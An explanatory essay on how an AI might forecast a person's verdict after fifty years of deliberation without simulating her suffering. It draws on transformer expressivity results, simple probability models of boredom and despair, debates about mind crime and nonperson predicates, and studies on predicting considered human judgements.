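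Compressing a search into a predictor also requires running the search many times to produce the training examples. An AI could similarly emulate thousands of other people for fifty years each and train a predictor on their verdicts. It would then never have to simulate the founder, but it would already have simulated a great deal of boredom and despair in those other people.

### Combining steps in a tree

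In a simplified case, the founder has only three possible states. She favours the institute, is undecided or favours the hospital. A letter from a patient moves her one step towards the hospital, and a good lecture on long-term research moves her one step towards the institute. If she already favours the option an event would move her towards, her state doesn't change. Each day's event can then be described by a three-row table that gives her evening state for each possible morning state.

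Two such tables combine into one. If the letter comes on Monday and the lecture on Tuesday, the combined table takes "institute" to "institute", "undecided" to "undecided" and "hospital" to "undecided". It also has three rows, so it can be combined with the table for Wednesday and Thursday. Fifty years contain about 18,250 days, each with its own table, so combining the tables in pairs leaves 9,125 after one round, 4,563 after two and one after 15. The AI then looks up the founder's state on the first day in that final table and reads off her verdict.

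The order of events still matters. Someone who favours the hospital on Monday morning still favours it on Tuesday evening if the lecture comes before the letter, but is undecided if the letter comes first. The tree fully accounts for this, so path dependence alone doesn't make step-by-step simulation necessary.

The tree reduces serial depth, since all the combinations in one round can happen at the same time. It doesn't reduce the total work, because getting down to one table takes 18,249 combinations. But if nothing from outside disturbs the founder and every day follows the same table, the AI can combine the table with itself to cover two days, then combine the result with itself to cover four, and so on. Fourteen doublings cover 16,384 days, and six more combinations of tables already computed cover the full 18,250.

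Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can do this for any process with a finite number of states, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. They also showed that two layers are enough for states in a line, like the founder's three, although the network has to get wider as the sequence gets longer. They then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 100-step sequences from 19 such processes. For every process, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. They don't claim that the trained networks used the tree specifically.

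The tables are impossible to build for anything as detailed as a brain. Simulation follows only the state the founder is actually in, but the tree needs a row for every state she might be in, because it works on year 26 before anyone knows how year 25 ends. If 300 yes-or-no facts described her, the table would have more rows than the observable universe has atoms. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and if each could only be on or off, the number of rows would have about 26 billion digits.

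The AI could still use the tree if it found a reliable way to simplify her thinking into a small number of states. Ten opinions combined with ten moods, for example, would need only 100 rows.

### Solving the deliberator's problem

A spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting any of the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, the easiest way to predict the total a careful accountant will get from a column of figures is to add them up independently. The forecaster doesn't need to know the order in which she adds them or when she takes breaks, but does rely on her to get the right answer too.

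Like the spectator, AlphaGo's *value network* predicts who will win from a given position without playing out the rest of the game. Silver, Huang and colleagues compared it with playing games to the end using their strong policy network and averaging the results. The value network was nearly as accurate and used 15,000 times less computation.

When DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network on complete games, it memorised the outcomes, because consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, and the two errors became almost equal. The founder's diaries might have the same problem as the complete games, because even thousands of entries would all come from one life.

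Solving the problem predicts the deliberator's answer only if she also tends to get it right. AlphaGo Zero gives some evidence that a system can be better at solving a problem without being better at predicting people's answers. DeepMind compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero became a much stronger player, but the other network was better at predicting the moves of human professionals. Professionals make mistakes, and a network trained on human games has seen many of them.

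Parts of the founder's question have right answers that she would probably find in fifty years, such as how many patients the new wing would treat or whether the institute's research plan contains a basic error. The AI can investigate these directly. It is less clear whether there is a right answer to how much a patient today matters compared with one in a century, and philosophers disagree about this. Even if there is one, the AI would need reasons to think the founder would find it. If she would make a predictable mistake, a forecast of her verdict has to include it.

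### What a fixed number of layers can compute

When a transformer answers immediately, it passes its input through a fixed number of layers (16 in the largest chess model), so its serial depth does not depend on how long or difficult the question is.

Computer scientists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it while their size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results agree. If some widely believed conjectures are true, these transformers cannot reliably determine whether a route exists from one point to another in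 a large network of one-way streets.

They would also have trouble with some processes that have very few states. Suppose the founder ranks five causes, and each day's event can rearrange the ranking in any way. There are only 120 possible rankings. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that, under one of those conjectures, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot track the ranking through sequences of every length unless its width grows faster than any power of the length. This is no obstacle for fifty years of daily changes, because the tree needs only 15 rounds.

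Language models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, known as a *chain of thought*. The model reads each step back in before it writes the next, so every step adds serial depth. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps as the input gets longer:

- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little, and probably still can't solve the one-way-street problem.
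- If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any process with a finite number of states, including the ranking of five causes.
- If the number can grow like any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that includes predicting Rule 110.

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one step for each step of the machine, so in that construction the model gets its extra power by following the path. But a model predicting the founder's decision doesn't have to write out her own steps. It could write twenty steps about her past grants and the strongest objections to each application without imitating any day of her life.

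Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important problems require more serial computation, which more parallel computation can't replace. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. They propose that predicting cellular automata, simulating many interacting particles, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial. A shallower network can sometimes compensate by being exponentially wider, but then it is as impractical as the table of brain states. As evidence, they cite experiments on mathematics benchmarks in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among many shorter chains of the same total length.

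An inherently serial problem can still have smaller shortcuts. For example, the theorems do not rule out a square-root speedup for Rule 110, so the paper's claim that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating every step is too strong.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the theorems about Rule 110, typical cases may be easier than the worst case, and approximate answers easier than exact ones. A coarser question may also be easier to answer. For example, a computer can establish fairly quickly that a very large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be impractical.

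### From short deliberations to long ones

No one has deliberated undisturbed for fifty years and reported a verdict, so a predictor for the founder would have to learn mostly from shorter deliberations. If those lasted a month, it would have to extend what it had learned to a deliberation 600 times longer. Researchers call the ability to handle inputs longer than those seen in training *length generalisation*, and transformers are often bad at it.

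Liu, Ash and colleagues found a simple example of how this can fail. They trained transformers to read a string of 0s and 1s and say whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. One method that works for a string of any length is to store only "even" or "odd" and switch at each 1. But their transformers seemed to have learned to count all the 1s together and then recall whether that count was even. In strings of 100 random 0s and 1s, the count is usually close to 50. Accuracy fell on counts that were rare in training, and it fell sharply on longer strings. Training the transformers to write out each intermediate state, and to pay more attention to recent states, kept their accuracy perfect in these tests.

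A predictor of human verdicts might learn that people usually end up close to their first opinion, which may be accurate over a month but badly wrong over fifty years. Tests on other month-long deliberations wouldn't reveal the long-term error.

A larger model or more data of the same kind may not help a predictor generalise to longer inputs. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), success varies from problem to problem for reasons that are still unclear, and in many cases neither model size nor the number of examples is the critical factor. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) proved for some simple transformers that length generalisation occurs when the network's internal behaviour on long inputs can be reproduced by its behaviour on shorter ones from training. That condition would fail for the founder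 if something happens to people in their thirtieth year of thought that has no counterpart in the first month.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) found in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that lengthening training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. Their result is about strings of symbols, but if something similar holds for people, records of a few people who thought about a question for decades could be more useful than records of thousands who thought about it for a week.

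More training on the same short examples can make transformers worse at handling longer inputs. In experiments described in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on longer inputs improved and then declined, peaking after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 training steps with a standard training method. Without weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small, the peak came at 44,000 steps, but by the end of training one measure of accuracy had dropped to almost half its maximum. The proposed explanation is that the models adapt too closely to the length of their training examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the problem substantially.

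A model can also avoid long inputs by reasoning in segments and carrying only a summary from one to the next, as in the Sudoku experiments in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Each segment stays about as long as those in training, while the total length of the reasoning can vary by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as significantly easier than true length generalisation, which remains hard to achieve reliably over large increases in length. A predictor could handle the founder's fifty years in the same way, forecasting one month, summarising her state and starting the next month from the summary. This would work only if the summary were a reliable coarse-graining of her thinking.

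## When boredom and despair drop out of the forecast, and when they cannot

An AI that forecasts the founder's fifty years month by month has to decide whether its monthly summary should mention her mood. Leaving out bad moods could mean any of three things. The moods might have no effect on her verdict, so that she would reach the same one after fifty contented years. They might affect it, but only in a way that a few facts can capture, such as whether she is in despair at the end. Or the AI might make its forecast without anyone, real or emulated, feeling the moods.

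A forecast can account for an event without simulating it. A life insurer, for example, can forecast next year's deaths among its customers with one multiplication. Similarly, if the founder would despair in year thirty, lose faith in long-term research and choose the hospital, then a correct forecast is "hospital", even if the AI reaches it in a millisecond and nobody suffers. If she doesn't want a worn-out version of herself to decide where the money goes, she has to define the verdict differently, because a faster way of predicting the same verdict would give the same answer.

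An emulation of the founder could also go through decades of misery and then choose what she would have chosen without it. The misery would not have affected the verdict, but the emulation may still have suffered.

### Moods that wash out

The simplest reason to ignore a mood is that the founder's views converge whatever happens on the way. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how strongly she favours the institute, and each year of thought removes 10% of the gap between her current score and the one she would eventually settle on. After fifty years, 0.9^50 of the gap remains, or about 0.5%. Two versions of her who start 60 points apart would then be about 0.3 points apart.

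A spell of despair fades in the same way. If it lowers her score by 30 points at the end of year 12, only about half a point of that remains in year 50. If it comes at the end of year 49, 27 points remain. So even with strong convergence, the forecaster can ignore early despair but not late despair. A permanent low mood does not fade. If it takes 2 points off her score every year, it lowers the attractor itself, and she settles about 20 points lower, where the yearly correction of 10% cancels the yearly loss.

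Whether human values converge is disputed. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one contributor denies that reflection would lead all human values to the same endpoint. Another argues that Catholicism would not survive reflection, because it is false, so a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian (someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter) might end up agreeing. The forecaster only needs different versions of the *same* founder, with the same upbringing and evidence but different bad years, to reach the same conclusion. That seems more plausible, but it doesn't follow from anything about human values in general.

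A mood can also drop out of the forecast because it only slows her down. Suppose the founder needs thirty years of productive work to get through all the relevant arguments, and her conclusion depends only on those arguments. If she loses a third of her time to boredom, she finishes in year 45 and reaches the same verdict. If she loses half, she has done only 25 years' worth of work when the fifty years run out, and her verdict may depend on which arguments she hadn't reached. The forecaster then needs to know roughly how much time she loses to boredom, but not on which days.

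The definition could also restore the emulated founder's mood to its rested, first-day state every morning without changing her memories. The forecaster would then not have to track how her mood carries over from one day to the next. But the founder would still remember what she concluded on bad days, and rereading a despairing page in her notes might persuade her again. Resting her only before the final verdict would help even less, since she would keep all the opinions she formed while miserable.

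Finally, the effects of mood might cancel if the definition averages many runs of the deliberation. Suppose each run ends in a number, which is positive if she favours the institute. Without moods the number would be 2, and moods add a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4. A single run then favours the institute about 69% of the time. The average of 100 independent runs has a standard deviation of only 0.4, so it favours the institute almost every time. The AI can calculate this without simulating any of the runs.

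But if despair also lowers the number by 3 in every run, the average falls to −1 and favours the hospital more than 99% of the time. Averaging removes the differences between runs and leaves whatever they have in common. Despair seems unlikely to make long-term research look more worthwhile in half the runs and less worthwhile in the other half, so the AI would need evidence about which way despair usually shifts the result before relying on the average.

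### Moods that end or steer the deliberation

Boredom cannot drop out when it determines the *stopping rule*, which is whatever decides when the deliberation ends and the verdict is taken. Imagine that the founder examines one consideration after another, and that each independently favours the institute with probability 0.6 and the hospital with probability 0.4. She stops as soon as one side leads by k considerations and announces the leader. A standard result about gambling gives the probability that the institute wins:

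0.6^k / (0.6^k + 0.4^k)

If she is patient enough to wait for a lead of five, the institute wins 88% of the time, and she examines about 19 considerations on average. If boredom makes her settle for a lead of three, the institute wins 77% of the time. If she is so bored that she decides on the first consideration, it wins only 60% of the time. Boredom affects the verdict by making her stop sooner, without changing what she thinks of any consideration.

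The AI still doesn't need to simulate the founder's boredom here, because one number, k, summarises its whole effect. But k is not enough if her boredom depends on how the deliberation is going. People often lose patience when they have been going back and forth without progress. If the founder gives up when the two sides have been level for a long time, her verdict may be little better than a coin toss. The AI then has to track both her patience and the current lead, which is still far fewer numbers than it would need to simulate her brain.

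A fixed period of fifty years removes this problem only if the founder keeps thinking. She might get bored and stop considering the question in year twelve, but stay at her desk until the last day. Boredom would then determine when the deliberation ended, even though the period was fixed.

Mood can also decide which arguments the founder pursues. A hopeful founder might spend a month on what the institute could discover, and a gloomy one might spend it on how often research institutes fail. If each argument leads to others of the same kind, a small early difference can last. Pólya's urn is a standard model of this. Suppose the founder starts with one argument on each side. Every week she adds an argument to one side, with a probability proportional to the number already there. After fifty years she endorses the side with more arguments.

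At the start, each side has an even chance. If a gloomy first week leads her to work on the case for the hospital, its chance of winning rises to about 75%. A second such week raises it to about 87%. Later work doesn't reliably offset this early lead, because she is more likely to work on whichever side is ahead. By year forty, she has about two thousand arguments, so one more from a gloomy week makes almost no difference.

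In the convergence model, the forecaster can ignore a bad first year but not a bad last one, whereas in Pólya's urn the first weeks matter most. An AI that knows only that the founder will have about three bad years can't tell how much they matter until it knows which model is closer to how she thinks.

The urn is strongly path-dependent, but in any given week the odds of every later event depend only on how many arguments each side has, not on the order in which she found them. The AI could therefore start its forecast in year twenty from those two counts alone.

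### A two per cent chance of despair each year

Despair can also change the founder's values for good. Suppose she has a 2% chance each year of falling into a lasting despair, meaning one from which she doesn't recover within the fifty years. The chance is the same every year, whatever has happened so far. She gets through one year unaffected with probability 0.98, two years with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and fifty years with probability

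0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

She therefore has a 36% chance of never falling into lasting despair. The AI calculates this with one line of arithmetic, without simulating any of the years.

To forecast the verdict, the AI also needs to know what she would choose in each case. Suppose she has a 90% chance of endorsing the institute if she remains unaffected, but only a 20% chance if she despairs. Her overall chance is then 0.36 × 90% + 0.64 × 20%, or about 45%. The hospital is now the more likely verdict, although it would have only a 10% chance if she could not despair. An AI that left despair out because it is unpleasant, or because the founder would rather not despair, would be predicting a different deliberation.

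It matters a great deal that the despair lasts. If she also had an 18% chance each year of recovering, her chance of being in despair in any given year would settle at about 10%. The AI could then ignore when her earlier episodes happened if her verdict depended only on her state at the end, but it would have to count them if each one left her slightly more pessimistic even after she recovered.

The forecast depends heavily on the yearly rate, which would have to come from evidence about real people. At 1% a year, 61% of founders like her would remain unaffected after fifty years, but at 3% only 22% would. An error in the rate too small to notice over a few years could reverse the forecast.

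An average rate of 2% can mislead in another way. Suppose that half of the people who resemble the founder are resilient and never fall into lasting despair, while the other half have a 4% chance each year. The average at the start is still 2%, but 56% remain unaffected after fifty years, compared with 36% if everyone had the same 2% chance each year. The vulnerable people tend to despair earlier, so the chance of despair among those who remain keeps falling. If the founder had already thought for twenty years without despairing, that would be evidence that she was resilient, and the forecaster ought to use it.

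### When the summary stops being enough

The calculation gets harder if the chance of despair depends on which arguments the founder meets. Suppose some are bleak, such as the argument that she cannot know whether anything she funds for the long term will do good, because nobody can foresee what effects a donation will have in a century. She has a 1% chance of lasting despair in a year spent on ordinary arguments and a 5% chance in a year spent on bleak ones.

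If her reading list is fixed in advance, with forty ordinary years and ten bleak ones, the chance that she remains unaffected is 0.99^40 × 0.95^10, or 40%. The order doesn't affect this number, so the AI only needs to count the years of each kind.

A more realistic model lets one year's reading influence the next. Suppose that after an ordinary year, the founder has a 90% chance of another ordinary year, a 9% chance of a bleak one and a 1% chance of lasting despair. After a bleak year, she has a 75% chance of another bleak one, a 20% chance of returning to ordinary arguments and a 5% chance of lasting despair. The AI can put these numbers in a three-row table and multiply it by itself to cover all fifty years, as it did with the earlier table of her opinions. If she starts with ordinary arguments, about 35% of possible founders have not fallen into lasting despair after fifty years. This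 calculation accounts for bleak arguments leading to more bleak arguments without following anyone's thoughts.

That works if any two histories that end in the same row give the same odds for everything later that affects the verdict. Finding two histories that match on a summary but lead to different odds shows that the summary is insufficient.

For example, two versions of the founder might reach year twenty, both reading ordinary arguments and both free of despair. One has found a convincing answer to the bleak argument about donations, while the other couldn't answer it and put it aside. The three-row table puts them in the same row, but the second is in much more danger of despair the next time a related argument comes up. The AI can repair the summary by recording whether she has answered that argument. If there are twenty important arguments, and she may have answered each one, failed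 to answer it or never met it, there are 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A computer can handle a table with that many rows, and most of them would describe combinations she is very unlikely to reach.

If the order in which she meets the twenty arguments also matters, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. And a person who thinks for fifty years won't work through a list that someone else has prepared. She will invent new arguments, often by combining older ones, and the AI can't give an argument its own column before anyone has thought of it. To find out which arguments she would invent, the AI may have to do much of her thinking itself. At that point the summary has stopped saving most of the work. (The AI might still be able to work through the arguments without reproducing how she feels about them, in the same way that a doctor can reason about a frightening diagnosis without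 being the frightened patient.)

An incomplete summary may still give useful limits. Suppose the AI can't tell how the founder's thoughts will affect her chance of despair, but has good evidence that the chance always stays between 1.5% and 2.5% a year, whatever she has been thinking about. Then the probability that she remains unaffected after fifty years is between 28% (0.975^50) and 47% (0.985^50), however complicated the effect of her earlier thoughts is. If she would still endorse the institute with probability 90% when unaffected and 20% when in despair, the overall probability that she endorses it is between 40% and 53%.

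That range is too wide to show which verdict is more likely. It could still be enough to decide whether to pay for something now, if a wrong payment would be much worse than a delay. The limits are also only as reliable as the evidence used to set them. If one argument in year thirty could suddenly raise her chance of despair to 50%, the range would be wrong, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

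### Despair as evidence

Despair can inform the founder's judgement as well as distort it. Suppose the hospital's new wing would treat severe depression, and she has never been depressed. If she went through a year of despair, she might learn how bad depression is and come to value the wing much more. A definition that removed the despair would then also remove evidence she had good reason to consider.

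The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative. Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024) summarises her argument that a new experience can change a person *epistemically*, by teaching her something she could not have learned without it, and *personally*, by changing her point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which may also change someone's goals and core preferences. Other people's descriptions cannot fully replace the experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of someone who has never tasted durian fruit. She can hear that it smells like dead rats and that people either love it or hate it, but she still won't know what it tastes like or how much she will like it.

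If Paul is right, the founder can't reliably predict her own verdict by imagining a year of despair, but someone else might be able to predict it. A fruit seller who has watched thousands of people try durian could perhaps estimate that someone with the founder's tastes has a 70% chance of finishing it, even if he has never tasted it himself. Similarly, an AI could compare how people rated mental health care before and after severe depression. It would need to know how the experience changes people's choices, but not necessarily what the experience is like.

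People may also be better at imagining unfamiliar experiences than Paul suggests. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* argues that her strict definition of transformative experience leads to a strong conclusion but misses a more interesting question, which is how people can get better at imagining themselves in an unfamiliar situation. If the founder spent several months listening to depressed patients, she might learn part of what a year of depression would have taught her. A forecaster who knew that could expect her to reach the same verdict with less direct experience.

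The fruit seller's method depends on having other people to observe. Many people have experienced despair, but if some lesson comes only from decades of undisturbed thought, nobody has learned it yet. The AI would have to predict the lesson from more general knowledge of the founder and the question, or report that its odds were very uncertain.

The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether despair damaged the founder's values or taught her something. If despair leads her to choose the hospital, two observers could disagree about that, and so about whether she should trust the verdict, but still make exactly the same forecast. The person who writes the definition has to take a side, because she must decide whether despair is something to prevent, wait out or learn from.

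### Whether a predictor could feel what it predicts

Nobody would think that the calculation 0.98^50 feels despair, but an emulation of the founder's brain that ran for all fifty years might well, if emulations can feel anything. A useful predictor could fall anywhere between the two, and it is hard to know how much detail it could contain before the feelings became real.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that produces the right words without any thinking. A team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far, until the hour is over. In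 another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one sensible reply prepared for every possible remark, and the machine follows the branches.

The programmers might make the replies convincing by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine could hold an excellent conversation as Aunt Bertha, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. A similar table could contain the founder's verdict for every course the fifty years could take. If she would despair under certain conditions, the entry for those conditions would be the verdict she would give in despair, and looking it up would presumably cause no suffering.

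Block uses his machine to argue about intelligence, and the argument doesn't directly establish anything about feelings, but he also recalls one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that bears on them. Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any. So an AI might accurately predict the founder's most despairing diary entry without feeling despair. By the same argument, an AI's failure to complain is poor evidence that nothing inside it is suffering.

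*Behaviorism and psychologism* criticises the machine example by arguing that the machine's use of language, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper that claims no machine could pass such a test by memorising its answers. The size of the table makes that claim plausible. Even if a person had only a thousand sensible remarks available at each turn, thirty turns would give 10^90 possible conversations, and a table of fifty-year deliberations would be larger still.

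A predictor that could actually exist must therefore compute many of its answers instead of storing them all, and some of those computations might involve feelings. Making the table might also have involved suffering, depending on how the programmers produced its entries. Block allows them to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say from a psychological or physiological theory of her. If they did this by emulating her brain, any suffering would already have happened, as it would with a predictor trained on emulated lives. Using statistics about how people like her had behaved in the past would have added no new suffering.

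Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* gives the main argument for expecting a very accurate predictor to have feelings. Astronomers eventually predicted the planets' motions by simulating simplified versions of them moment by moment, accurately enough to reveal Neptune from its effect on the orbit of Uranus. An AI trying to predict people as accurately as possible may do something similar. It would have to explain people's behavior, including why they talk about having experiences. The model that does this best might be so much like a person that it is one, though not necessarily the person it is meant to predict.

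Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what causes them and what they cause, supports this conclusion. If something in the predictor is caused by failure, makes every project look pointless and leads to the same words and choices as the founder's despair, a functionalist has reason to call it despair. Block doubts functionalism, partly because of a thought experiment in which a crowd of tiny people controls a body by together imitating the organisation of a human mind. The body would behave normally, but it is hard to believe that the crowd as a whole has a mind.

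The philosopher John Searle observed in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. By the same reasoning, a simulation of despair need not involve any despair. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does add numbers. The two sides disagree about whether simulated despair is more like the rain or the addition, so neither comparison can settle the question.

Keeping the predictor abstract, so that it works with odds and uncertainties and never represents one particular person in a particular mood, might not avoid the problem. Yudkowsky says it would be very convenient if it did, but nobody knows that it does. The parts of a model that its designers label "abstract" still exist in the computer and still affect one another, and the whole might be conscious. This objection is fair against a detailed model of the founder's mind that happens to use probabilities.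 It is weak against the three-row table, where "lasting despair" is only the name of a row and nothing in the table does what despair does in a mind.

The amount of detail needed depends on what the AI is trying to predict. Yudkowsky is concerned with the model that predicts people as precisely as possible, and such a model might have to represent how one gloomy thought led to the next during a terrible winter. To estimate the odds that the founder chooses a hospital or an institute, the AI might need only the probability that such a winter would change her mind. But if her mood affected her arguments in complicated ways, the AI might need the more detailed model.

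Nick Bostrom calls moral harm that happens inside an AI's computations "mind crime". *Mindcrime introduction* describes an AI that tries to predict a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. To find the best explanation of his behaviour, the AI might consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about him. If running a hypothesis about a suffering Fred creates someone who suffers, the AI could create an enormous number of victims, and might then kill them by deleting the hypotheses that prove wrong.

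Suppose the AI estimated the founder's odds, in the example with a 2% yearly chance of lasting despair, by running 10,000 emulations of her for fifty years each. About 6,400 of them would fall into despair, and together they would spend more than 180,000 years in it. The formula gives the chance of despair exactly, without running any emulations. If the emulations do feel what they seem to feel, their despair is a strong moral reason to look for a short summary, even when the AI has enough computing power to do without one.

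Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that an AI applies to a model before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this requirement but be useless, because the AI could never run anything. The hard part is finding a test that returns "definitely not a person" for models good enough to predict people. Yudkowsky wrote that he had only trivial nonperson predicates.

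The test could allow the AI to think about a person but rule out some ways of doing so. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar distinction between banning a hypothesis and banning particular ways of considering it. An AI could reason about the founder's emulation without running it, but that reasoning would have to pass the test too, because a long enough chain of reasoning about exactly what the emulation would think might amount to running it. Another commenter asked why personhood should be all or nothing, since most people care more about a dog than about a fly. If personhood comes in degrees, an uncertain forecast from a very simple model might be better than an accurate one that creates something with even a small capacity to suffer.

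There is still no agreed way to decide such cases. Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, finds it surprisingly inconclusive whether AI systems are persons. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Both dangers could arise for the founder's AI. It may spend her money in a way she would reject if its model of her is too crude, or create someone who suffers in her place if the model is too detailed.

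Suppose the founder had instead asked whether to fund a campaign for the rights of emulated people. Her verdict would depend on which computations she came to believe can suffer. An AI would have reason to settle which computations can suffer before choosing how to predict her, in case the method itself caused suffering. When a commenter suggested leaving such problems to the AI, the reply was that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

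## Experiments on predicting people's considered judgements

Whether an AI can forecast the founder's thinking a month at a time depends partly on how well anyone can predict a person's later opinion from an earlier one. In a 2018 study, researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit Ought tried to measure this. They asked people questions, recorded each person's answer three times as the person kept thinking, and tested whether algorithms could predict the last answer.

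### Fast and slow judgements

The researchers originally had much longer deliberations in mind. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides about the pilot, gives the example of what someone would think of a politician's claim after five days of research. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* mentions five hours per judgement. Collecting many judgements of either length would be very expensive, so the researchers planned to gather many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and have an algorithm learn when the quick ones were a good guide to the slow ones. Ought saw this as practice for training fast AI systems to predict careful human judgement, much as a chess network learns to predict the result of a search.

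For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 probability judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a political claim was true and could search the web.

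On estimation questions, people had 15 seconds to make a fast judgement, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to reach the slow one. On political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People therefore had at most about four minutes to reach a slow judgement on an estimation question and eight on a political claim, and they could stop earlier.

The algorithms had to predict slow judgements that the researchers had withheld. The researchers also withheld the same person's medium judgement on that question and, 80% of the time, her fast one. An algorithm therefore usually had to rely on her answers to other questions and on other people's answers to this one. The researchers scored each algorithm by its mean squared error. If it predicted 70% and the person said 90%, the squared error was 0.2², or 0.04.

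Most of the algorithms used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answers from those of similar people. The nearest-neighbour version finds the most similar people, the matrix version describes each person and question with a few learned numbers, and a third version uses a neural network. Hierarchical regression instead pooled everyone's judgements of a question and estimated how they changed with more time. It ignored the question's wording and who was answering.

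| Method | Error on estimation | Error on political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Matrix collaborative filtering | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Nearest-neighbour collaborative filtering | 0.115 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Given the truth, predicting full confidence in it | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Given the truth, predicting the average judgement | 0.111 | 0.112 |

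On estimation, the best method had 29% less error than always predicting 50%, but on political claims it had only 10% less. Fast judgements were useful substitutes for slow ones. When the researchers removed 97% of the slow judgements from the training data, the lowest errors rose only to 0.112 and 0.127.

The last two rows of the table show how well an algorithm could do if it already knew the right answer. Predicting that everyone would be certain of the truth was worse than always predicting 50%, because people often weren't certain. If someone gives a true claim a probability of 60%, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.01. Predicting the average probability people gave to true claims when the claim was true, and the average they gave to false claims when it was false, worked much better. This beat every real algorithm on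 political claims, but on estimation it did worse than the regression, which could use other people's answers to the same question.

### Why the dataset failed

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of predicting slow judgements, partly because people's fast and slow judgements were too similar. There were already signs of this in an earlier pilot with somewhat different time limits. Evans reports that with more time, accuracy in the pilot rose from 59% to 79% on estimation, but only from 56% to 65% on political claims. Even the best fifth of participants stopped improving on political claims after about 200 seconds. In any one extra period, at most 13% of answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other.

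The researchers also couldn't separate differences between people from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in skill at all. This helps explain why the winning method could win without using information about who was answering. The judgements carried little information, since many were close to certain or close to 50%. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of the time couldn't learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

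Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more thought and have richer answers, possibly without a right answer, such as reviewing a book. They had tried one such task, asking researchers how useful particular papers were for their own work, but too few people volunteered. That task would have been closer to the founder's question, which depends partly on what she values.

### Digital twins

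Current language models have enough world knowledge to interpret a question that nobody in the study has answered. Researchers now use them to build *digital twins*, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as using one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes and backgrounds. In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers to about 150 of the survey's questions. Always guessing the most common answer would give 59.3% accuracy. The model is right 60.4% of the time when it knows only facts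 such as age and political leaning, and 72.8% when it has the interview and the person's other survey answers. A smaller model reached 75.2% after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

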